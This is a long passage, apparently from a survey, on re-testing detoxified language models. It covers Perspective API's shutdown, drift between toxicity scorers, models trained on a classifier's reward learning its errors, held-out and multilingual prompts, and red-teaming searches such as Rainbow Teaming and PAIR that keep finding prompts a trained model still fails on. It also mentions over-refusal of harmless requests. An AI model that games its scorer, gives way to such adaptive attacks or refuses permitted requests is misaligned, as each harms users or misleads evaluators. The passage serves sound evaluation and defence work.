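Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* promises service until 31 December 2026 and rules out direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access and for larger quotas after February 2026. The service was still running on 28 August 2026, when Hartmann and colleagues finished collecting scores from it. Teams that want to rescore old outputs should start early, because at one text per second, the 2.5 million continuations from a full RealToxicityPrompts run would take 29 days for each model.

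Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes the reproducibility problem permanent. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, so researchers already cannot rerun the version that produced a 2020 result. From January 2027 they will not be able to run any version. They can still score saved outputs with another classifier, but they will not be able to check the original Perspective scores.

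To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each request in place of a version number. A tester can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. But the archive has no scores for the outputs of future models. The RealToxicityPrompts sentences also come from web pages, and the two scorers may compare differently on text from a detoxified model.

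None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues examined solves the whole problem. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service has a single "latest" address, so OpenAI can change the model without notice, as happened with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable language models that take the definition of harmful content as a written instruction, so rewording the instruction changes the measurement. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. A saved copy of an open classifier at least stays the same between tests, although it also repeats the same mistakes.

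### Switching to a new scorer

A team that has to replace its scorer can keep the comparison intact by running the old and new scorers side by side:

1. Collect the stored outputs of both models, along with their prompts. If nobody kept the old model's outputs, generate new ones while the old weights are still available.
2. Score all the outputs with the old scorer in one session, while it still runs.
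3. Score exactly the same texts with the new scorer.
4. Ask people to label a sample from both models without telling them which model wrote what. Include texts on which the scorers disagree and texts that both rate as harmless.
5. Use these labels to set the new scorer's threshold and to estimate how often each scorer is wrong, separately for each model.
6. Report the change from the old model to the new one under both scorers, with the date of scoring.
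7. Keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it at every later test.

The second and third steps fill in all four cells of the opening table. If both scorers show the new model as worse, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of scorer. If they disagree, researchers have to use the human labels to decide. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend the control set for benchmarks such as HELM. If the control texts' scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove results they cannot rescore. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise researchers to treat published scores as outdated if the outputs behind them are unavailable.

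A threshold of 0.5 on one scorer may not be equivalent to 0.5 on another. Two scorers can flag the same share of the old model's outputs while flagging different texts, and their shares may differ on the new model's outputs. Adjusting the new threshold until the shares match therefore makes a chart of results look continuous without showing that the scorers measure the same thing. Human labels provide a standard independent of both scorers.

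### One classifier for the reward and the final score

A scorer can stay the same and still mislead if training used it as the target. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, trained GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main reward for an output $y$ was

$$r(y) = 1 - \text{Perspective}(y)$$

They then evaluated the models on 10,000 non-toxic test prompts that were separate from the training prompts. They drew 25 outputs for each prompt and scored them with Perspective, the same scorer used in training. In the paper's experiment on producing text with a positive tone, by contrast, one classifier supplied the reward and a different one measured the result.

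The objection to using one scorer for both is that a model can earn a better score in two ways. It can write less toxic text, or it can write text that Perspective wrongly rates as harmless. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let the score be $S = T + E$, where $T$ is how toxic a careful panel of people would find the text and $E$ is the scorer's error. If $T$ and $E$ are independent and roughly normally distributed, choosing outputs for their low scores reduces the true toxicity by only a fraction of the fall in the score:

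$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the true toxicity and of the error. If they are equal, a drop in the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 is 0.10 real improvement and 0.10 error. Reinforcement learning may inflate the measured gain further, because it can steer the model towards kinds of text on which the scorer's errors are unusually large.

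A second scorer with unrelated errors would show the true drop of 0.10. But if its errors are as large as the first scorer's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would show a drop of 0.15. A second scorer therefore removes only the part of the inflation that comes from errors the two don't share. Scorers trained on similar comments, or on labels that the first scorer produced, are likely to share its errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers across the field used Perspective's scores to label training data for detoxification methods, then graded the resulting models with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would still do well in such a test.

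Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's outputs with a separate classifier based on BERT, a smaller language model, so that Perspective would not both filter and evaluate them. But they used Perspective to clean the training data because it matched the final automatic measure most closely.

Some evidence suggests that gains under a shared scorer are not just an artefact. Cao and colleagues also had a second language model point out toxic passages, and they turned its comments into extra rewards. A model trained on these rewards alone did better on Perspective than one trained on Perspective's rewards alone. This suggests that the improvement does not come only from exploiting Perspective's quirks, but their method allows the second model to be given Perspective's reward, so the two may not have been fully independent. Cao and colleagues also report that human evaluation supports their approach.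 Welbl and colleagues provide a more direct check by comparing human ratings with Perspective's scores at different strengths of detoxification.

### What people thought of the high scores

Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each version of their model. A quarter came from toxic prompts. High scores had become rare after detoxification, so they over-sampled high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged each continuation in the context of its prompt. The possible answers were "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". Welbl and colleagues discarded the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

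The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The instructions left it unclear whether sarcasm, quoted abuse or neutral reports about crime should count as toxic.

On average, people found the detoxified models less toxic, and their ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores. The improvement was therefore real, even for the models whose training data Perspective had filtered. But among the individual outputs that still scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and this gap widened with stronger detoxification. After the strongest detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

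The rank correlation between human ratings and automatic scores (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship) also dropped for several versions, though not for all:

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter only | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Strictest data filtering and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
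| Both of these and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| PPLM only | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The output filter used the BERT classifier, yet BERT's correlation with human ratings held up at 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35. These figures don't fit a simple rule that a scorer loses its value once developers optimise against it. The samples were also small, with only three outputs left in the highest band when all three methods were combined.

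Words for identity groups explain some of the false positives. Among outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unchanged model to 30.2% after the strictest data filtering. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% of them false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

Because the meaning of a score depends on how common toxic texts are, successful training by itself makes a scorer's flags less reliable. Suppose a scorer detects 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With 10,000 outputs before training and 10,000 after, the results might be:

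| | Toxic outputs | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| After | 50 | 40 | about 100 | 29% |

The scorer is as accurate as before, but most of its flags are now wrong. The flagged share fell roughly sixfold, from 8.9% to 1.4%, while actual toxicity fell twentyfold, so in this case the automatic score understates the improvement. Further progress would barely lower the score, because false alarms would keep the flagged share at about 1% even if the model never produced anything toxic.

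If the tester knows the error rates, a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests recovers the true rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of outputs the scorer flags, $s$ is the share of toxic outputs it detects, and $f$ is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. With $q = 1.395\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the estimated share of toxic outputs is 0.5%, which is correct. But if the real $f$ were 1.2%, the same flagged share would mean a true rate of only 0.25%. Detoxification can change $f$ by altering what the model writes about and how, so estimating the error rates requires separate human labels for each model.

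In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of the raters said rating this material affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. To protect them, the researchers limited outputs scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the sample.

### Abuse that scorers miss

Scorers also miss toxic text, especially when the abuse depends on context. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks whether disabled people are a burden on the world. The reply "Yes, this is common sense" contains no offensive word but is toxic as an answer to that question. They tested models on 526 questions, scoring the answers alone and also having Llama Guard judge each answer together with its question.

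The chat version of Llama looked safer in the automatic scores than the model Yi and colleagues had detoxified. They attribute this to implicit toxicity that the tool did not detect. The explanation is plausible but favours their own method, so it needs support from human ratings, which they also call for. Judging the question and answer together evidently misses some toxicity too.

Perspective has the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which it systematically missed implicit hate speech. In another study they cite, researchers compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from Congress. At the best threshold, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets found, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

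The standard RealToxicityPrompts procedure makes such misses more likely because it scores the continuation without the prompt. Welbl and colleagues told their raters to treat "in nice houses" as toxic when it completes a sentence that says poor people don't deserve to live there. A classifier given only those three words has nothing to flag. This can hide a regression in a re-test. If training removes slurs but leaves the model agreeing politely with hateful questions, the toxicity score may fall even if the model now agrees with them more often than before.

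Perspective may also leave part of a long answer unscored. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. If the new model writes a few polite sentences before an insult, Perspective may not score the insult. The tester can split long answers into sections and score each one, but the highest score will then tend to rise with the number of sections, so the comparison also has to account for length.

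To find toxicity that the scorer missed, people have to read outputs it passed as harmless. In the earlier example, the scorer passed about 9,860 of the 10,000 outputs after training. If people read a random 300 of these and find nothing toxic, up to 1% of the passed outputs could still be toxic at 95% confidence, or about 99 outputs. That is more than twice the 40 that the scorer caught. Reading 3,000 without finding any would lower the limit to about 10.

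## Testing with prompts the model was not trained on

Even if people read every output, a test reveals little about how a model responds to new prompts if the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Developers often collect the prompts that led to abusive outputs, pair them with better answers, and train the model on the pairs. Running those prompts again mostly checks whether the model learned the better answers.

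### Three ways to pass an old prompt

Suppose the old model complied with the request "Write a nasty message to my neighbour about her cooking", and the developers trained it to decline politely. It may have memorised a refusal to that one sentence. It may have learned a surface cue, so that the word "nasty" now triggers a refusal wherever it appears. Or its behaviour may have changed more generally, so that it avoids abuse however the user asks for it. The model passes the old prompt in all three cases, but other prompts tell them apart:

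| Prompt | Memorised refusal | Surface cue | General change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request used in training | declines | declines | declines |
| "Write a nasty message to my brother about his car" | writes the insult | declines | declines |
| "Write my colleague something about his driving that will make him cry" | writes the insult | writes the insult | declines |
| "What causes a nasty rash?" | answers | declines | answers |

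The rash question belongs in the test because refusing it is an over-refusal, but would count as a success on a toxicity score. Real models are usually a mixture of the three. A base model doesn't refuse, but it can memorise a harmless continuation in the same way.

### How far a prompt is from the training data

Held-out prompts can be very close to the training data or a long way from it, and the distance determines what a low failure rate means:

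| Held-out prompts | Example | What a low failure rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | The neighbour request in other words | The model did not just memorise the sentence |
| New prompts from the same source | Another request from the same collection | Training works on typical prompts of that collection |
| New target groups or kinds of toxicity | A joke about disabled people, or a threat instead of an insult | The effect extends beyond the abuse covered in training |
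| New languages | The neighbour request in Hindi | The effect does not depend on English words |
| New settings | The same request to a chatbot playing a rude barman, or after 30 friendly messages | The effect survives a change of role or context |

The order is only approximate. A model could do well on Spanish prompts but fail on reworded English ones, so passing tests that are less similar to the training prompts doesn't make the more similar ones unnecessary.

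The new model's failure rate alone can mislead, because the held-out prompts may have been easier or harder for the old model too. It is safer to run both models on both sets of prompts and compare the relative reductions. If $a$ is the failure rate before training and $b$ the rate after it, a simple measure of how much of the improvement carries over is

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{1 - b_{\text{new}}/a_{\text{new}}}{1 - b_{\text{old}}/a_{\text{old}}}$$

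where "old" refers to the prompts used in training and "new" to the held-out ones. Suppose failures on the training prompts fall from 40% to 2%, a reduction of 95%, while failures on rewordings fall from 40% to 15%, a reduction of 62.5%. The carry-over is 0.66, so about a third of the improvement depended on the original wording. Whoever writes the rewordings should finish before seeing the new model's answers. Rewriting a prompt until it works is an attack on the trained model, which is a separate test.

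### New prompts from the same source

Researchers usually get unseen prompts by splitting one collection. Cao and colleagues took 85,000 training prompts and 10,000 non-toxic test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With 25 outputs per prompt, unmodified GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic output for 52.0% of the test prompts. The figure was 12.8% for DExperts, a decoding method that uses two extra models to steer each token choice. It was 4.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.7% for Cao and colleagues' own method.

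Memorised answers to the training prompts could not produce a result as low as 0.7% on new prompts, so the training clearly had an effect beyond the prompts it used. But the training and test prompts are both openings of English sentences from the same web corpus, and Perspective provided both the reward and the final score. The test set also leaves out toxic prompts, so the result does not show whether the model still continues abuse already in the prompt.

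Part of the gap between the methods may come from changes in Perspective. Cao and colleagues took the other methods' scores from papers published in 2022 and 2023, and Pozzobon and colleagues found that newer versions of Perspective tend to give lower scores. These changes cannot explain a fall from 52% to 0.7%, but they might explain some of the difference between 4.4% and 0.7%.

A random split can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets, because web pages quote one another and reuse stock phrases. Testers can reduce this problem by dropping test prompts that share long runs of words with the training data. Newer models may also have seen public prompt collections in their original training. This can make a model look worse, because it may have memorised the abusive second half of a sentence. The versions before and after detoxification usually share their original training,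 so this exposure should distort a comparison between them less than one between different developers' models.

### New target groups

*Detoxification for LLM* tested whether detoxification extends to a group missing from the training data. The researchers took only the passages about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion from a collection of hate speech, rewrote them without the abuse, and trained four models on the rewritten passages. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that often express hostility without slurs. The prompts covered the four categories in the training data as well as physical and mental disabilities, which the training data left out.

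The table gives the toxicity probability with 25 outputs per prompt, averaged over five runs. The scorer was Detoxify, and the last column applies the carry-over formula to the published figures:

| Model | Seen categories, before → after | Disability, before → after | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 79% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 92% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 97% |
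| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 94% |

Most of the improvement carried over, though less of it for GPT2-XL. The scores after training, 0.18 and 0.19, don't show this because the disability prompts were easier for GPT2-XL from the start. (The 0.42 that the paper's abstract gives as GPT2-XL's starting point is the score of a rival method, UniDetox.) With OPT-6.7B, UniDetox did slightly better than the new method on disability prompts, at 0.18, but clearly worse on the seen categories, at 0.26, so the choice of test categories can change which method looks best.

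These results support a fairly narrow claim, because disability was the only unseen category and hatred of one group often takes much the same form as hatred of another. The paper describes the split as a change of category rather than of domain. The results do not show that training on rewritten hate speech would also reduce personal threats or sexual insults.

### Abuse without offensive words

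Moving from open abuse to polite-sounding prejudice may be a bigger step than moving to a new target group, and the way DExperts works shows why. It combines the base model with an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The probability of the next token $x$ is proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

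where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1.5, the expert gives a slur a probability of 0.2%, and the anti-expert gives it 2%. The ratio is 0.1, and the slur keeps only about 3% of its original weight. For the word "lazy", the two probabilities might be 0.5% and 0.6%, so the word keeps 76% of its weight. DExperts would then do little to prevent a sentence that calls a whole ethnic group lazy.

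*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* tested GPT-2 Small for this weakness. On RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0%. On ToxiGen, 1.5% of outputs were toxic, which the study takes as evidence of "brittleness".

The 1.5% does not justify that word, mainly because the study did not run the unmodified model on ToxiGen. DExperts prevented most toxic outputs there if GPT-2 alone would have produced 10%, but made no difference if GPT-2 would have produced 1.5%. The study also reports using a subset of each collection without giving its size. With 200 outputs from each, the difference would be three toxic outputs against none, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With several thousand outputs from each, the difference would almost certainly be real. Outputs on ToxiGen could also run to 30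 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for something toxic. However, the study scored outputs with Perspective, which the researchers consider weak on implicit toxicity, so the true figure may be well above 1.5%.

The researchers also found that DExperts took 3.2 seconds per output on ToxiGen and 2.0 seconds on RealToxicityPrompts, and they suggest that difficult prompts require more computation. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, so generating 50% more tokens would alone raise the time from 2.0 to about 3.0 seconds.

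The study generated only one output per prompt, so its perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts could hide a low rate of toxic outputs. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, which used a larger GPT-2 and 25 outputs per prompt, 12.8% of prompts led to at least one toxic output despite DExperts. If the outputs were independent and all prompts equally risky, about 0.5% of single outputs would be toxic, a rate that a small sample could easily miss. The replication also penalized repeated words when it ran DExperts but does not list this penalty among the settings for the unmodified model, so DExperts may not be responsible for the whole change.

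*Detoxification for LLM* provides better evidence of a weakness because it ran ToxiGen prompts with and without DExperts. For GPT2-XL, the toxicity probability fell only from 0.54 to 0.48 on the four seen categories and from 0.40 to 0.36 on disability. That is a much smaller effect than the fall from 52.0% to 12.8% on RealToxicityPrompts, although the scorers and model sizes differ. DExperts did better with Falcon-7B, lowering the probability on the seen categories from 0.59 to 0.29, so its effect on implicit abuse seems to depend heavily on the model.

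### New languages

Detoxification in English can work surprisingly well in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models with DPO on the English pairs that Lee and colleagues had built. They then tested the models in 17 languages with RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 toxic prompts that professionals had either translated from RealToxicityPrompts or written for a particular culture. With 25 outputs per prompt, the average toxicity probability fell as follows:

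| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of those models' trainable parameters to save computing power, but retrained the two smallest models in full.

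The researchers also looked for the cause inside mGPT. They used English prompts to identify 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons (small units that respond to patterns in the text) as sources of toxic output. Turning these neurons down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English-only training, the same neurons were less active in every language. This is good evidence of a general change, because memorised English sentences or English surface cues would not easily explain it.

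Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT matches sentences that have the same meaning in English and another language. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matching, with a correlation of 0.73. A tester could use this measure to decide which languages to check most thoroughly, though the correlation comes from only 17 languages and one model.

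The results cover only languages that Perspective can score, which excludes the languages with the fewest resources. Li and colleagues also did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity had fallen. The finding does not extend to safety training in general, since earlier studies they cite found that refusals of malicious instructions carry over poorly from English to other languages.

A translated prompt may also miss the insults people actually use in a language. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) therefore took most of the 425,000 prompts in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* from web pages written in the 17 languages it covers. Toxic text was scarce in nine of the languages, partly because one source collection had already removed pages with swear words, so they added about 70,000 translated prompts. They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, drawing ten continuations of up to 512 tokens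 for each prompt.

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises as the amount of text available in a language falls. All six multilingual models in their comparison had their highest average toxicity in the group of languages with the least text. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was small, 0.216 compared with 0.197 in the group with the most text. For the largest BLOOMZ model in the comparison, with about 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.222 and 0.182, but the middle group scored lowest, at 0.169. Perspective may also be stricter in some languages than in others, and Jain and colleagues cite research that found this for German. Comparing the old and new model within each language largely avoids that problem.

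Testing only in English can lead a developer to pick the wrong version. Jain and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 7B, both preference-trained only in English. The version trained on AI feedback was less toxic in English, while the one trained on human feedback was less toxic in the other languages. The versions also differed in other ways, so the type of feedback alone may not explain the reversal.

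Detoxification can produce a larger improvement on a new set of prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* tested the same detoxified models on RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. DPO reduced the average toxicity score of Qwen3-8B by 13% on RealToxicityPrompts (from 0.452 to 0.392) and by 39% on PolygloToxicityPrompts (from 0.614 to 0.376). The methods also ranked differently on the two sets. ProFS, which removes directions associated with toxicity from the model's weights, beat DPO on RealToxicityPrompts with a score of 0.317 but was slightly worse on PolygloToxicityPrompts, at 0.388.

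### New settings

A chatbot that refuses to insult someone in its usual role may insult them when a system message tells it to play a rude character. Testers can check for this by repeating the same prompts under several personas, including some harmless ones, on both the old and new models. If the new model is less toxic than the old one in the default role but not under the personas, training has probably changed the assistant's usual manner more than its general behaviour.

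Long conversations are harder to compare because each user message depends on the model's last reply, so the two conversations soon diverge. One solution is to write a fixed conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, and have each model write only the final reply. This preserves the paired design, but the earlier replies may be ones that neither model would have written. Alternatively, a person or another model can play the user throughout. This is more realistic but takes many more conversations, because differences between conversations add noise.

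Long prompts may draw more toxic text than short ones. Jain and colleagues' prompts, which average about 400 tokens, drew more toxic text than the shorter prompts of RTP-LX, and they think the length is probably the reason. Their prompts also drew more toxic text than messages from real chatbot users did. They suspect this is because preference tuning protects models better against what users typically write than against raw web text. They did not test either explanation. Still, a developer whose test prompts are all short requests should also try pasting in a long, hostile comment thread and asking for the next comment.

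### How hidden prompts wear out

Keeping prompts out of the training data is not enough if developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, because the selection effect applies to versions as well as prompts. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 1,000 hidden prompts. The standard error of each score is 0.95 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 8.2% on average, and a developer who released that version would report an improvement that didn't exist. Its expected failure rate on 1,000 fresh prompts would still be 10%.

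In practice the effect is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be about 8.7%. A larger test also reduces the effect. With 10,000 prompts and independent errors, the best score would be about 9.4%. When the versions really differ, choosing the best score tends to pick a better model, so only part of the apparent gain is false.

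AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has one set of practice prompts that developers can use while they work on a model and a hidden set that determines the official grade. The benchmark covers many hazards besides hateful language, but the same arrangement would suit a toxicity test. If the two sets come from the same source and a model does much better on the practice prompts, the developer has probably tuned it to them.

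A hidden set of prompts can become less useful even if nobody outside the testing organisation reads it. If the results show that a model does badly on threats, the developer can collect more training data about threats. The model may improve, but the set no longer shows how it handles a category that the developer overlooked. The prompts can also leak during the test, because a tester who uses a model on the developer's servers has to send them there.

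Testers can keep unseen prompts useful for longer by limiting how many versions a developer may submit and by publishing a broad grade instead of exact scores for each category. Eventually they will need new prompts, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. To keep results comparable, they should run the earlier model on the new prompts too, which is possible only if someone has kept its weights or still offers access to it.

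## Searching again for prompts that still work

People write held-out prompts without seeing how the new model will answer them, but a hostile user can reword a request the model declines, notice which version gets closest to an insult, and build on that. A new search copies this behaviour by having people or a program try prompts on the trained model and use its answers to decide what to try next.

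### Why a fixed list can miss what a search finds

Suppose a prompt $x$ makes up a share $q(x)$ of a test collection, and the model fails on it with probability $p(x)$. The expected failure rate is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$$

Detoxification changes $p$, but $q$ stays the same as long as the tester reuses the same collection of prompts. In a search, $q$ changes too, because the attacker tries more of the kinds of prompts that this particular model fails on. If 1 in 10,000 possible prompts still works, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A search may find one much sooner if failed attempts help the attacker choose what to try next.

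In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) ran the same automatic search for attack prompts against several chat models, then tried each model's prompts on the others. An attack counted as successful if at least one of four answers was unsafe. Prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, and those from Vicuna 7B 3% of the time, while prompts from a search against Llama 2 itself worked 95% of the time. Testing Llama 2 with only the Mistral prompts would therefore have made it seem nearly immune.

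Prompts also transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round. This is a problem for re-tests, because their prompts come from the older and usually less safe model. But two versions of one model have more in common than Mistral and Llama 2 do, so the gap between them is probably smaller.

### Attacker, target and scorer

Searches differ in their details, but they repeat the same loop:

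1. An attacker, which can be a person or a language model, writes a prompt or changes an earlier one.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers it.
3. A scorer rates the answer.
4. The attacker uses the rating to choose the next attempt, and the loop continues until the time or money runs out.

Samvelyan and colleagues store the prompts they find in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. At each step, their program picks a prompt from the grid, and a language model rewrites it to suit a different cell. Another language model compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in that cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. A prompt that works for one kind of harm can therefore become the starting point for another. The search succeeded less often when the program wrote every prompt from scratch instead.

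Other programs train the attacker itself. After each batch of attempts, reinforcement learning makes prompts like the successful ones more likely.

### Two measures from Llama 2

While developing Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023, Meta tested each new candidate on prompts that had led to unsafe responses in earlier rounds. On average, the candidates handled 90% of these prompts safely. Meta also counted how many new prompts leading to unsafe responses each tester found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

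The 90% comes from re-testing old failures, so it includes the selection effect, and some of the prompts may also have influenced the training. The hourly rate comes from new searches and works out to about 33 minutes of testing per successful prompt at the start and 2 hours 13 minutes at the end.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. If developers patch 90% of the known failures in every round but testers still find 1.8 new ones per hour, the repair rate is high but the model is no harder to attack. Meta's falling hourly rate suggests this did not happen with Llama 2. Even so, at the final rate, 10,000 people who each tried as hard as Meta's testers for one hour would find about 4,500 violating prompts. Meta's definition of a violation also covered crime and unqualified advice, so the figures are not specific to toxicity.

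The number of working prompts found per hour depends on the testers as well as the model. It falls if the most inventive testers leave or if everyone gets bored, and it rises as people learn new tricks. A fairer design has the same people attack the old and new models in random order, without knowing which is which.

### People attacking four kinds of model

An Anthropic team came close to that design. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The software assigned models at random, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made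 38,961 attacks on four kinds of model, each in three sizes of up to 52 billion parameters:

| Model | Safety measure | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | About the same at every size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Not significantly harder than the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | The software generates 16 replies and shows the two that a preference model rates as least harmful | Hardest at every size |
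| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training towards replies that the preference model rates highly | Harder as size increased |

Developers trained the preference model on choices that workers made while attacking the largest prompted model. When workers then attacked the two kinds of model that relied on it, they were searching again after developers had used the results of an earlier search. Workers attacked the prompted model most often, 17,739 times at the largest size, because Ganguli and colleagues needed those attacks as training data.

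The result for the prompted model is the clearest reason not to rely on fixed tests. In Anthropic's earlier work, fixed tests had shown that the example conversations in the prompt reduced toxicity, especially in larger models. But people who could adapt to the model's answers found it about as easy to attack as a model without those examples.

The result for rejection sampling needs more caution because Ganguli and colleagues observed that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. They also measured success partly with preference-model scores, which favours the two kinds of model that relied on a preference model. The workers' ratings don't depend on the preference model, so they are a useful check. But about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results mostly reflect what those people thought to try.

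### A second search after training on the first

Samvelyan and colleagues offer a direct comparison of held-out prompts with a new search. They ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They had a larger Llama 2 model write safe refusals to 1,200 of these, trained the smaller model on the refusals, and kept the other 300 prompts for testing. Then they searched again, this time against the trained model. They also tried PAIR, another automatic method, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request for one specific harmful behaviour. The table gives the attack success rates:

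| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts from the first searches | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| New search with 2,000 iterations | 92% | 39% |

GPT-4 scored the answers in the first and last rows, and Llama Guard scored those for PAIR. The 0.3% is one prompt out of 300. The new search still found working prompts in 39 of the 100 cells of its grid, although the held-out test alone suggests that training had almost eliminated the problem.

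The 39% is the share of cells in which the search ended with a working prompt after many attempts, not the share of hostile messages that succeed. The paper gives batch sizes of 16 and 32 in different places, so 2,000 iterations correspond to between 320 and 640 candidates per cell on average, before a filter removed about a quarter of them. The fair comparison is with the 92%, because both figures come from the same procedure with the same number of iterations. On this evidence, training made the model much harder to attack with this method, but a persistent attacker could still find many working prompts.

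The experiment used one small model, and most of the ten kinds of harm it covered, such as fraud and illegal weapons, have little to do with toxicity. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to make the model more robust. That seems likely, although each round trains the model against this particular attacker.

System messages can affect the search's success almost as much as training. Meta had withdrawn an old system message that stressed safety because it caused too many refusals of harmless requests. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave that message to the untrained model, the search succeeded in 51% of cells instead of 92%. The searches before and after training therefore need the same system message, as in a re-test.

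### Testing each defence against every method

A model that resists the method whose finds it trained on may still fail against another one. A grid can check for this. With two search methods, it looks like this:

| | Prompts from method A | Prompts from method B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A's finds | Does the training work on similar prompts? | Does it also protect against B? |
| Model trained on B's finds | Does it also protect against A? | Does the training work on similar prompts? |

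Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, built such a grid with six methods. (This is not the Lee team that detoxified GPT-2.) They took 1,024 prompts from each method, had the small chat model Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. Each of the six copies then answered prompts from all six methods, and Llama Guard scored the answers.

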